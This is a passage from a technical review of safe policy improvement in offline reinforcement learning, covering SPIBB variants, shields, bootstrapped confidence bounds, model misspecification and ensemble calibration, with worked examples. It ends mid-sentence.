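The counterexample refutes the proof, though not necessarily its conclusion. The hub has only one action, so every policy matches the baseline there and no algorithm could do harm. Soft-SPIBB might still satisfy an unproved bound. But the published theorem covers almost no realistic problems, and other work had already relied on it. According to Scholl and colleagues, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* and a doctoral thesis on autonomous driving both repeated the claim that the method is provably safe.

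### The repair

Nadjahi and colleagues had also proved a theorem that doesn't use the assumption, but it applies only to "advantageous" policies. A policy is advantageous if, in every state, following it for one step and the baseline afterwards is on average at least as good as following the baseline throughout. Their algorithms produce such policies if they stop after one round of improvement, but not when they run to the end.

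Scholl and colleagues added the missing condition as a second constraint on the policy and called the result Adv-Soft-SPIBB. They also found a gap in the proof of the other theorem. It applied Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of independent observations, to action values computed from the estimated model, which are not such averages. The repaired version estimates an action's value by averaging the returns that followed it in the data.

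With these changes, every state satisfies

$$V^{\hat\pi}(s)-V^{\pi_B}(s)\;\ge\;-\frac{\varepsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ is a limit on the absolute value of the return of a single run. The proof is short:

1. The difference in value between two policies is the sum, over all future visits, of how much better the new policy's choice of action is, measured by the baseline's true action values.
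2. Replace the true action values with the estimated ones. Each estimate is off by at most $e(s,a)\,G_{\max}$, so by the budget constraint the replacement costs at most $\varepsilon G_{\max}$ per visit. The discounted number of visits is $1/(1-\gamma)$.
3. What remains is the improvement according to the estimated values, which the new constraint keeps from being negative.

The proof doesn't track error terms from one state to the next, so their growth doesn't matter. The error term is also smaller, because it concerns one average return per state-action pair instead of a distribution over next states. This removes the factor $2^S$ from the logarithm, which falls from 25.8 to 8.5 for Wet Chicken at $\delta=0.05$.

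The theorem requires the returns in each average to be independent. Two visits a few steps apart in the same trajectory are followed by mostly the same rewards, so their returns are dependent. Wet Chicken has no episodes, so all its visits come from one trajectory. The guarantee there is again approximate unless the algorithm uses only widely spaced visits.

The guarantee also lets the policy change very little. With $G_{\max}=40$, keeping the possible loss on Wet Chicken to 8 requires $\varepsilon=0.01$. If 5,000 steps of data were spread evenly, each state-action pair would have 40 visits, and at $\delta=0.01$ the policy could shift about 0.7 percent of its probability from one action to another. With a million steps, it could shift about 10 percent.

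### Ten thousand runs

Scholl and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, each with 10,000 runs per algorithm. They chose the settings for performance in one set and to make the bounds meaningful in the other.

The performance comparison included two algorithms that penalise uncertainty instead of restricting the policy. The reward-adjusted MDP of Petrik and colleagues subtracts an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ from the reward of each state-action pair. DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration) estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Scholl and colleagues had to modify DUIPI because it sometimes chose actions that appeared nowhere in the data.

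Penalising algorithms had the best mean performance on both benchmarks, with the reward-adjusted method leading on Wet Chicken. In the worst 1 percent of runs, the algorithms that restrict the policy did better, especially with little data, though DUIPI overtook them on the random MDPs as the data grew. Ordinary planning did so badly in its worst runs on Wet Chicken that its curve is off the published graph.

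Among the restricting algorithms, the ranking had little to do with the proofs. The best, by mean and by worst 1 percent, was a new heuristic without any guarantee, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. The approximate Soft-SPIBB, whose proof had failed, was second. The repaired algorithm was slightly behind it, and the two original SPIBB algorithms were last. Even the repaired algorithm had no useful guarantee in this comparison, because its best settings were $\delta=1$, at which the theorem holds with probability at least zero, and, on Wet Chicken, $\varepsilon=1$, which allows a loss of 800.

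For the second set, Scholl and colleagues chose settings at which each bound should hold in at least 99 percent of runs. They left out SPIBB, since a threshold of around two million would simply have returned the baseline. The baseline was a slightly more random one that earns 29.5. They ran the repaired algorithm with error terms from Hoeffding's inequality and with error terms from Maurer and Pontil's, which are smaller when returns vary little. The table gives the mean of the worst 1 percent of runs next to the value that each method certified:

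| Steps of data | Repaired, Hoeffding | Repaired, Maurer–Pontil | Certified for both | DUIPI | Certified for DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

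Every bound held in all 10,000 runs of each setting, so the true violation rate for a given setting is probably below 0.03 percent, compared with the 1 percent the user had allowed. At 5,000 steps, even the worst 1 percent of runs averaged slightly more than the baseline and about 8 more than the certified value.

The repaired algorithm's certified value is the baseline's return minus a constant, so it stays at 21.5 however much data there is. The theorem therefore bounds the loss relative to the baseline but can never certify an improvement. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises the certified value to 25.5 but restricts the policy more. With a million steps and Hoeffding's inequality, the worst 1 percent drops from 32.1 to 30.9.

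DUIPI's bound rises with the data, and from 500,000 steps it is well above the baseline, so a user would know that the new policy is better. This makes it the most useful of the bounds, but it also has the weakest proof, because it relies on a first-order approximation of how errors spread, ignores correlations between them, and assumes normally distributed action values. The same was true of the t-test and the bootstrap in candidate testing.

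In these experiments, neither an invalid proof nor an unusable threshold led to unsafe behaviour. Copying the baseline, wholly or in part, seems to provide most of the protection, regardless of the theorem. How far this applies elsewhere depends on the environment. When the boat goes over the waterfall, it only loses its position, and the random MDPs reward reaching the goal but have no penalties. Neither benchmark contains a rare event that does permanent damage, like the breakdown that fails to appear in 12 records more than half the time.

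### Lower thresholds

Later work has reduced the number of visits that the SPIBB theorem demands. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, attack the factor $2^S$ by rewriting each transition as a chain of yes-or-no questions. If an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first question is whether the next state is the first one (yes with probability 0.5). The second, asked only after a no, is whether it is the second one (yes with probability 0.6, since $0.5\times0.6=0.3$). Each question has two possible answers, so $2^S$ becomes $2^2$. In exchange the model has many more states, but their number enters only through a logarithm. The threshold becomes

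$$N_\wedge=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{8S^2A^2}{\delta},$$

where $\zeta$ is the allowed loss. The chain of questions exists only in the proof, so the algorithm itself doesn't change.

For Wet Chicken with a loss of 8, this gives about 1.18 million visits instead of 2.07 million. The saving grows with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues say it reaches a factor of 10 for around 100 states, although their formula gives about 5 in their own example. A second bound, based on the beta distribution, lowers the threshold somewhat further. They acknowledge that the required numbers of visits remain infeasible. With 100 states, the example still needs over 10 million visits per pair.

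Their experiments therefore work backwards from a small SPIBB threshold to the loss that the old theorem would allow, then find the lower threshold at which the new theorem allows the same loss. This converts a threshold of 7 on Wet Chicken to 4. On the 25-state grid, the version with the beta bound needed about half as much data as SPIBB to begin improving on the baseline. This is a real gain in performance, but the two thresholds are equivalent only in that the theorems allow the same loss, which is in the thousands. The theory gives no reason to think that 4 visits are as safe as 7 in any sense a user would care about.

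### Estimated baselines and shields

When the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, for example because the baseline is a group of people, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* replaces them with frequencies from the data. If the data contain 50 visits to a state and an action was taken on 4 of them, its estimated probability is 0.08. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a version that gives all actions equal probability in a state that never appears in the data.

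That default could be a weak point. The baseline is copied because it behaves sensibly where the data are thin, but in an unrecorded state the copy acts at random. On Wet Chicken, random behaviour scores 20.7 and the baseline scores 29.8. The new policy will seldom reach unrecorded states if it mostly takes well-recorded actions, but an experienced operator's judgement may matter most in rare states.

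Galesloot and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that the baseline is safe to fall back on. They combine SPIBB with a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions from the policy. The user specifies the unsafe states, the target states, and the possible transitions. The method uses the data to build an interval for each transition probability, then computes each action's worst-case probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. It removes an action if this probability is at most $1-\theta$, where the user chooses $\theta$. It splits the baseline's probability on removed actions equally among the remaining ones, and SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline.

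The shield again relies on containment, since its guarantee holds if all the true transition probabilities lie within their intervals. Galesloot and colleagues choose the intervals so that this happens with probability at least 0.9. Their random MDPs have 50 states, four actions per state and four possible outcomes per action, so about 800 intervals must contain the true values at once. At that confidence level, a margin of 0.1 either way requires roughly 480 visits to a state-action pair. At 3 visits, the SPIBB threshold they use on that benchmark, the margin is more than 1 and the interval rules out practically nothing.

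When intervals are this wide, some states may have no action that meets the safety requirement, although the theorem assumes that every state has one. In practice, the method allows the action that comes closest in those states, and any that are nearly as good, but the guarantee no longer applies there. This is most likely with small datasets, where the shield helped most in the experiments.

The guarantee also covers each action separately and ignores risks already taken. Suppose an action leads to a trap with probability 0.19 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where another action leads safely to the target. With $\theta=0.2$ the risky action passes, because an agent that takes it once and then behaves well succeeds with probability 0.81. An agent that keeps taking it falls into the trap within ten steps with probability 0.88.

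Galesloot and colleagues ran each of their four benchmarks 1,000 times. With little data, the shielded versions of SPIBB and DUIPI generally beat the unshielded ones, both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. With enough data, the difference mostly disappeared. The clearest case was a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Their version of Wet Chicken has a large penalty for going over the waterfall, so poor decisions lose much more reward than in the tests of Scholl and colleagues. The worst runs of at least one method averaged below −60. They still set the Wet Chicken threshold by hand, at 7. The improvement guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline, which can earn less than the organisation's previous policy.

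## Learned models that cannot represent the true environment

Wet Chicken has only 25 positions, so even a modest log contains many visits to each. But a robot's joint angles and velocities are continuous, and its log may never contain the same state twice. Counting visits is then useless, and the planner has to use function approximation, fitting a formula or neural network with a limited number of adjustable parameters. The fitted function applies what happened in one state to similar states. If no setting of its parameters reproduces the true environment, the model is misspecified, and collecting more data doesn't correct that.

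Suppose the two-speed machine breaks down at full speed with probability 0.01 when it is cold and 0.05 when it is hot. The log includes the temperature, but the planner fits a model with a single breakdown probability for full speed. The old policy used full speed only in short bursts, so 90 percent of the full-speed records come from a cold machine. The fitted probability converges to $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.05=0.014$, and under the fitted model, always running at full speed is worth 15.80. But this would keep the machine hot nearly all the time, so it would actually earn little more than 10.26, less than the 12 earned at reduced speed.

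With 1,000 full-speed records, the 95 percent upper limit on the breakdown probability is about 0.02, and the planner certifies a return of about 14. With 100,000 records, the certified return rises to about 15.7, even further above the true return. The model fits the log well on average, but the new policy operates in the one condition where it fits badly.

### An interval that shrinks around the wrong value

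Let a policy's true return be 10, and suppose that the estimate from a fitted model converges to 11. If one trajectory contributes a standard deviation of 5, the estimate from $n$ trajectories is roughly normal with mean 11 and standard deviation $5/\sqrt n$. The usual 95 percent lower bound subtracts 1.645 of these standard deviations. It is valid whenever the result is at most 10, which happens with probability

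$$\Phi\!\left(1.645-\frac{\sqrt n}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a correct model, whose estimate converges to 10, the second term disappears and the probability is 95 percent for every $n$.

| Trajectories | Average bound, correct model | Average bound, wrong model | Wrong model's bound is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.36 | 9.36 | 74% |
| 100 | 9.18 | 10.18 | 36% |
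| 400 | 9.59 | 10.59 | 1% |

With only 4 trajectories, the wrong model's bound would still be valid 89 percent of the time, because the interval is wide enough that an error of 1 usually does not invalidate the bound. Scarce data therefore hides misspecification. The interval also narrows the same way under both models, so a user cannot identify the wrong one by watching it narrow.

The direction of the error also matters. If the estimate converges to 9 instead of 11, the bound is valid 99.6 percent of the time with 25 trajectories and almost always with more. But the bound never rises above 9, so the user may reject a good policy.

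### Bootstrapping a learned model

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, accepted the risk of model error in exchange for needing less data than importance sampling does. Their method computes a 95 percent lower bound on a new policy's return as follows:

1. Draw $n$ trajectories with replacement from the $n$ in the log.
2. Fit a transition model to this resampled log.
3. Simulate the new policy in the fitted model many times and average the returns.
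4. Repeat the first three steps 2,000 times, sort the averages and report the 100th smallest.

The spread of the 2,000 averages shows how much the estimate depends on which trajectories are in the log. It can't reveal an error that all 2,000 models share. Hanna and colleagues name two sources of such error. One is the model's default for state-action pairs missing from the data, though the user can choose a pessimistic default. The other is a model class that doesn't include the true environment. They consider this second source more serious because it persists even with unlimited data.

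They also derive a limit on the error. Let $p(\tau)$ be the true probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the new policy, $\hat p(\tau)$ its probability in the fitted model, $w(\tau)$ its importance weight and $T$ the number of steps. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then

$$|\hat V-V|\;\le\;2\,T\,r_{\max}\sqrt{2\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\!\left[w(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{\hat p(\tau)}\right]}.$$

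The expectation is the relative entropy between the new policy's true and modelled trajectories, rewritten as an average over the old policy's data. It splits into single-step errors, each weighted by how much more often the new policy reaches that point than the old policy does.

For the machine with one breakdown probability, the relative entropy is 0.0006 for a cold full-speed step and 0.028 for a hot one. It averages 0.0034 over the full-speed records in the log, but close to 0.028 under permanent full speed, about eight times as much. An ordinary test of fit would therefore miss most of the error. Hanna and colleagues recommend testing the model on held-out records and weighting the errors by importance, which would count hot steps in proportion to how often they occur under permanent full speed.

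The formula is too weak to use as a correction to the bound. For a 100-step task with rewards between 0 and 1 and a total relative entropy of 0.01, it allows an error of 28 in a return that cannot exceed 100. Part of this error arises because the proof uses loose forms of two standard inequalities. The sharper forms reduce the constant by a factor of four, which lowers the error to 7, but that would still cancel much of what the model gained over importance sampling. The true relative entropy is also unknown.

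### A wrong model that happened to be safe

Hanna and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In mountain car, they divided positions and velocities into cells and built a table of transitions. The old policy acted at random, and the new one reached the goal in about 35 steps. If the log had no record of an action in a cell, the model kept the car in place. This default is pessimistic because each step gives a reward of −1.

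The second problem, CliffWorld, involves steering a point through a continuous plane with cliffs, where a fall incurs a large penalty. The true dynamics are linear with random noise. One version of the method fitted a linear model, which can match them exactly. The other fitted a polynomial with a constant and the squares and cubes of the state variables but no linear terms, so it could not reproduce a linear relationship.

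The experiments used 400 logs of each size for mountain car and 100 for CliffWorld, and took the true return from a million simulated runs. The share of bounds above the true return was generally around or below the permitted 5 percent in both problems. In mountain car it was mostly far below, though every method could exceed 5 percent when a log contained only two trajectories. With CliffWorld's 100 logs, an observed rate of 5 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

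These results depend on the sign of the model's error, so they do not show that misspecification hardly matters. The polynomial model underestimated the new policy's return, so its bound quickly settled at a value that was too low, like the estimate that converges to 9. The procedure does not ensure that a wrong model will underestimate the return. Hanna and colleagues say that overestimating it would make the method unsafe, but their experiment includes no such case.

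### Correcting the model with the records

Their second method uses the model for a first estimate and the recorded trajectories to correct it. It applies the bootstrap to the weighted doubly robust estimator, which Thomas and Brunskill had proposed in 2016. Rearranged, the estimator is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\hat v(s^i_0)\;+\;\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t\,w^i_t\,\Big[r^i_t+\gamma\,\hat v(s^i_{t+1})-\hat q(s^i_t,a^i_t)\Big].$$

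Here $\hat v$ and $\hat q$ are the model's state and action values for the new policy, and $w^i_t$ is the importance weight of trajectory $i$ up to step $t$, divided by the sum of these weights over all trajectories. The bracket compares what happened at one step with what the model predicted. If the model is right, the brackets average zero and leave the first term unchanged on average. If the model is wrong, the weighted sum of the brackets approaches the model's error as the data grow.

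For the machine run permanently at full speed, the model with a single breakdown probability gives an estimated return of 15.80. At each hot step, the machine breaks down with probability 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.014, so the bracket averages $-0.95\times0.036\times15.80=-0.54$. If we treat the machine as hot from the start, its discounted running time is 10.26 steps, so the total correction is $10.26\times(-0.54)=-5.54$. The corrected estimate is 10.26, exactly the true return.

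However, the correction needs long full-speed runs in the log. If the old policy chose full speed with probability 0.2 at each step, only about one trajectory in ten million begins with ten such steps. The method removes the bias in the limit, but brings back much of the noise that the model was meant to avoid. In CliffWorld, the polynomial model made the doubly robust bound worse than weighted importance sampling alone until the log was fairly large. When the log is small, the estimate is also biased towards the old policy's return, as Thomas had already measured.

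Hanna and colleagues still prefer this method when the quality of the model is unknown. It can't be used when the old policy's action probabilities are unknown, and it works badly if the new policy is deterministic, because most trajectories then have weight zero. In both cases they use the model alone, so nothing corrects its bias.

### When resampling is valid for a regression

The bootstrap's assumption about resampled estimates is reasonable for the plain average of a large sample. A value computed from a fitted model depends on the data in a more complicated way. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) asked when the assumption still holds for such values.

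Learned transition models and fitted Q-evaluation are two ways to estimate action values. Fitted Q-evaluation does this by repeated regression. It starts with a guess at the values, adds each recorded reward to the discounted guess for the next state, fits a function to these sums and repeats. The two approaches give the same answer when every state-action pair has its own entry in a table.

Their theorem covers this tabular case and requires bounded rewards and sufficient coverage, which means that, for some $\epsilon>0$, every pair the new policy can reach has a probability above $\epsilon$ in the data. The difference between the interval's actual and nominal error rates then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the dataset grows. For a finite table, the coverage condition means that the data source sometimes produces every pair the policy can reach. The condition almost never holds with continuous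 states or actions.

It is not enough to assume the weaker condition, common in this literature, that no state-action pair is more than some fixed factor likelier under the new policy than in the data. The estimate can still jump, because a pair that is absent from the data gets a default value, which a single record replaces completely. If a pair occurs once in a large dataset, about 37 percent of resamples leave it out. The resampled estimates then switch between the default and that one observation, and neither provides much information about the true value.

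The other problem is small samples, in which the bootstrap underestimates the true variation.

Kostrikov and Nachum offset the two problems with two heuristics. The first smooths the jump by mixing a default distribution into every estimate:

$$\hat P_\kappa(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{d(s,a,s')+\kappa\,P_{\text{default}}(s'\mid s,a)}{d(s,a)+\kappa},$$

where $d$ denotes shares of the dataset and $\kappa$ is a small constant. With this change, they prove that the intervals are valid in the limit even without coverage. But the intervals are valid for the value under the mixed model, which differs from the true value. Because $d$ is a share and not a count, the default keeps its influence however large the dataset gets. A pair that makes up 1 percent of the data gives the default a weight of 9 percent at $\kappa=0.001$, whether there are a thousand records or a billion. The repair therefore introduces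 exactly the kind of error that makes an interval shrink around the wrong value.

The second heuristic widens the intervals by adding two copies of each record to the data, one with a fixed amount added to the reward and one with the same amount subtracted. An amount of $\sqrt{3/2}\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ would be enough to offset the undercoverage, but at $\gamma=0.999$ that is about 1,225 times the largest possible reward. The amount used in practice was a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation, which carries no guarantee.

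On Frozen Lake, with 200 datasets of each size, the plain bootstrap covered the true value too rarely, and far too rarely with fewer than 50 episodes. The noisy rewards brought coverage close to the nominal level, usually slightly above it. The noise increases the overall variance of the rewards by only about 4 percent, so most of the benefit probably comes from states where all recorded rewards are the same and resampling alone creates no variation.

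Kostrikov and Nachum also tested neural networks, to which the theorems no longer apply, on the simulated robots Reacher, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They replaced the mixing formula with weight decay, a standard penalty on large network parameters. Without weight decay, some intervals from fitted Q-evaluation were so far off that they lay outside the published graphs, and those from transition models diverged. With it, the results were much better than those of importance sampling with a bootstrap, but some intervals in HalfCheetah missed the true value, which Kostrikov and Nachum attribute to the strong regularisation. They ran five random seeds per method, enough to find large failures but far too few to tell whether a 95 percent interval covers the truth 95 percent of the time.

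More data does help when a table can represent the environment. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains*, prove that a bootstrap that simulates new logs from the estimated transition table is valid in the limit, even if the old policy changed over time. In 1,000 repetitions on a six-state version of RiverSwim, their nominal 95 percent intervals covered the truth 92 to 97 percent of the time in the better-sampled settings. Coverage was weakest for rarely visited state-action pairs. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns of undercoverage in small samples when the new policy differs greatly from the old one. Su and colleagues leave function approximation to future work.

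### Pseudo-counts instead of visit counts

SPIBB copies the baseline wherever an action has too few visits, so it needs a substitute for visits when states don't repeat. Laroche and colleagues use a pseudo-count that gives partial credit for nearby states:

$$\tilde N(s,a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\max\big(0,\;1-d(s,s_i)\big),$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance between states. Ten records of the same action at distance 0.3 count as 7 visits, and records at distance 1 or more count as nothing. Their algorithm, SPIBB-DQN, combines this with a deep Q-network, which is a neural network trained to predict action values. It applies the usual SPIBB rule when it computes the value of the next state.

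The finite-state theorem does not cover this case. Its radius assumes that $N$ visits are $N$ independent draws from the same next-state distribution, but a pseudo-count pools draws from different distributions. Two positions on either side of a cliff edge may be 0.1 apart and have completely different outcomes. The distance also depends on the units of each variable, so changing the units of velocity changes which actions count as rare. The radius is also infinite when the number of states is infinite. Laroche and colleagues' proof that their training rule gives the same answer as the model-based algorithm covers only finite MDPs, and a neural network adds fitting errors.

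The navigation results were still good. A simulated helicopter starts at a random position and velocity, and can apply forward, backward or no thrust along each of two axes. Exceeding the speed limit ends the run with a reward of −1, and leaving the area ends it with a reward that depends on the exit point. Random noise affects position and velocity. The baseline was a partly trained network, randomised so that it sometimes took lower-rated actions.

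Laroche and colleagues used 300 runs to compare thresholds on logs of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions. An ordinary deep Q-network, equivalent to a threshold of 0, did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 percent of runs averaged the lowest score the task allows. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10 percent of runs with thresholds of 8 or more. A further test varied the noise, and thresholds of 5 and 10 still gave safe improvements when it was high. The reward-adjusted method of Petrik and colleagues failed at every setting tried.

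So copying the baseline provides protection that the theorem can't explain, as it did on Wet Chicken. The evidence comes from one task, though, and Laroche and colleagues chose it partly because Euclidean distance makes sense there. Two camera images, by contrast, can be close pixel by pixel but show very different situations.

### Robust planning with approximate values

When the state space is large, a robust planner can't store a separate value for every state, so it also has to approximate the robust value function, even if it has the right uncertainty set. Most theory uses a linear approximation, a weighted sum of a few features of the state.

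Tamar, Mannor and Xu introduced function approximation for large robust MDPs in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (2014). In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017), Roy, Xu and Pokutta developed methods that learn from a simulator without building a transition model. Their uncertainty set consists of the simulator's unknown transition probabilities plus a known range of deviations. Panaganti and Kalathil combined these ideas in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2020). They note that earlier guarantees for learned robust policies cover only the tabular case, and that the function-approximation algorithms of Roy and colleagues can evaluate a policy but are not guaranteed to find the best one.

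Their algorithm alternates between fitting the robust values of the current policy by least squares and choosing the best action under the fitted values. If $V$ is the policy's robust value function and $\bar V$ the fitted one, the error satisfies

$$\|V-\bar V\|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-c}\left(\|V-\Pi V\|+\frac{\beta\rho\,\|V\|}{1-\beta\lambda}\right),\qquad c=\frac{\beta(2-\lambda)+\rho\gamma}{1-\beta\lambda}.$$

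$\Pi V$ is the closest approximation to $V$ that the features can represent, so the first term is the approximation error, which more data doesn't remove. The second term arises because the algorithm has no access to the simulator's probabilities, so it uses a simplified range of deviations, some of which would make a probability negative. $\rho$ measures the difference between this range and the correct one. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far into the future each update extends.

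The constant $\beta<1$ comes from an assumption similar to one that Tamar and colleagues made. For every model $P$ in the set and every transition, $\gamma$ times the transition's probability under $P$ must be at most $\beta$ times its probability in the simulator. At $\gamma=0.95$, no model in the set can make a transition more than about 5 percent likelier than it is in the simulator. If the simulated machine breaks down with probability 0.02, the set can't include a model in which that probability is above about 0.021. The set also excludes any model that allows a transition that never happens in the simulator.

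Panaganti and Kalathil's guarantee is narrower still, because it also requires $c<1$, which simplifies to $2\beta+\rho\gamma<1$. Probabilities add up to 1, so $\beta$ is at least $\gamma$, and the condition can hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.5. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than 0.1 percent of an immediate one. Panaganti and Kalathil mention that they make an assumption about the discount factor and report that the algorithm works in experiments that violate it.

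For the final policy, they limit the long-run shortfall from the best robust value to

$$\frac{2\sqrt{C_1C_2}\;c}{(1-c)^3}\;\delta_{\Pi},$$

where $\delta_{\Pi}$ is a limit on the approximation error and $C_1$ and $C_2$, both at least 1, describe how unevenly the policies visit states. This version assumes $\rho=0$. With $\gamma=0.4$, $\beta=0.45$ and $\lambda=0$, the multiplier is at least 1,800.

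Neither formula contains a term for the distance between the true environment and the set. The term with $\rho$ compares two versions of the planner's set, and Panaganti and Kalathil assume that the true model is in it. Under function approximation, even a set that contains the true model isn't enough to certify a return, because the fitted robust value can be higher than the real one. A certified bound would have to subtract the approximation error, which is unknown.

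In their experiments, Panaganti and Kalathil trained policies on the default settings of three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, mountain car and swinging up a two-link arm). They then tested the policies with random actions mixed in and, for the pole, with different gravity, pole length or force. Over 100 runs, the robust policies did consistently better than non-robust ones and about as well as an earlier robust method that used neural networks. The results are good evidence that robust training helps, but none of the tests compared a policy's return with its guaranteed value.

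### Whether an ensemble's spread covers its error

Methods for larger problems often measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models fitted to the same data from different random starting points or to different resamples of it. The planner is more cautious where the models disagree. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) subtracts a multiple of an ensemble's uncertainty estimate from the reward. The penalty matters because, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an optimiser searches for actions with high predicted returns and so tends to find the model's mistakes.

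Theory usually assumes that the estimated uncertainty is large enough to cover the true dynamics. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), for example, assumes that the true dynamics stay within a known multiple of the model's standard deviation, and calls this assumption very common.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured how well a published ensemble meets this standard. The ensemble comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), which uses it to train policies for a four-legged robot from recorded data. Five small networks on top of one shared network predict the robot's next state, and the standard deviation of their predictions becomes a penalty on the reward. If errors followed a normal distribution with this standard deviation,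 68 percent of them would be smaller than one standard deviation. The actual share was 16 percent for predictions one step ahead and 4.6 percent over 100 steps. To reach 68 percent, the standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100 steps.

The user can compensate for a constant shortfall by raising the weight of the penalty, but no single weight is right if the necessary factor grows with the length of the forecast. Singh attributes part of the growth to the software feeding the ensemble's average prediction back to all five networks at each step, which keeps their differences from accumulating. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the 100-step figure from 4.6 to 33 percent.

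The shared network is another cause, because the five small networks can disagree only about information it passes to them. Singh retrained ensembles with separate forecasts and tested them on unseen episodes. They reached 42 percent with a shared network and 48 percent with three fully independent networks.

Misspecification would remain even if the networks were independent. Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Five models of the hot-and-cold machine, each with a single breakdown probability, would all converge to 0.014 and show no disagreement.

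The spread was much better at ranking errors. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, so large disagreement reliably indicated a poor prediction. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022), an earlier benchmark, also tested ranking. It used ensembles to predict which of two policies would do better from a given state, and scored how well their confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones. Most of the variations it tested brought no large or consistent improvement.

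Singh's test covers only one robot with one gait, in ten 20-second episodes. Nobody recorded whether the published ensemble was trained on those episodes. The percentages refer to predicted joint positions, velocities and similar quantities, not returns, and Singh trained no policy. An optimised policy would probably visit states where the model is worse than on the recorded trajectories, so coverage there could be even lower.

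Recalibration partly helps. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought the share of errors within one standard deviation to about the right level, but at 100 steps only 84 percent were within two, compared with 95 percent for a normal distribution. Safety bounds depend on these large errors. On episodes that the retrained models had never seen, the multipliers came within ten percentage points of the target in only 72 of 180 individual checks, although the pooled figure at 100 steps was 67 percent. *UNIQ* (2026) rescales the spread of estimated action values using conformal calibration, a related method. Conformal guarantees require the calibration data to resemble the data in later use, and a policy optimised to behave differently undermines that resemblance.

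*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) uses disagreement between learned models only as a stopping rule. Its planner improves an already trained policy by simulating futures in a learned model and shifting each predicted state, within a fixed radius, towards lower value. It ends a simulation as soon as two models in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold. On Reacher with altered physics, the full method did better than the original policy, but without the stopping rule it did worse, even though it still planned for the worst case within its radius. The paper gives no formal guarantee. A stopping rule requires the ensemble's disagreement to rank its errors correctly but not to measure their size, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

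## A recommender and an insulin controller in changing environments

A model that fits an entire log perfectly can still be wrong about next month, because a customer's tastes change with the seasons or a patient's body starts to respond differently to insulin. A policy that would have been better throughout the logged period may be worse by the time it runs. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) built a safe-improvement method for this situation and measured how often the usual test fails.

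They treat the environment as a series of MDPs, one for each episode (a complete run, such as one day of treatment). Write $R_i(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$. After $k$ episodes, the algorithm has to choose a policy $\hat\pi$ for an episode $m$ steps further on, so that

$$\Pr\big(R_{k+m}(\hat\pi)\ge R_{k+m}(\pi_B)\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

The candidate-and-test procedure of Thomas and colleagues instead checks a policy's average return over past episodes. Suppose the two-speed machine comes from an ageing fleet, and the breakdown probability at full speed rises by 0.005 per episode, from 0.01 in the first to 0.035 in the sixth. Full speed is then worth 16.81, 15.56, 14.49, 13.56, 12.74 and 12.01. The average is 14.20, and the baseline earns 12, so a test with enough data would approve full speed, even though it earns less than the baseline in the seventh episode,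 at 11.36.

### How far performance can move

If the environment can change arbitrarily, no amount of data helps. Two fleets with identical histories could have breakdown probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 tomorrow. Only an algorithm that never departs from the baseline is sure to meet the guarantee.

A common remedy is to limit the change from one episode to the next. Let the next-state probabilities move by at most $\epsilon_P$ in L1 distance at every state and action, and the expected rewards by at most $\epsilon_R$. Chandak and colleagues prove that the return of any fixed policy then moves by at most

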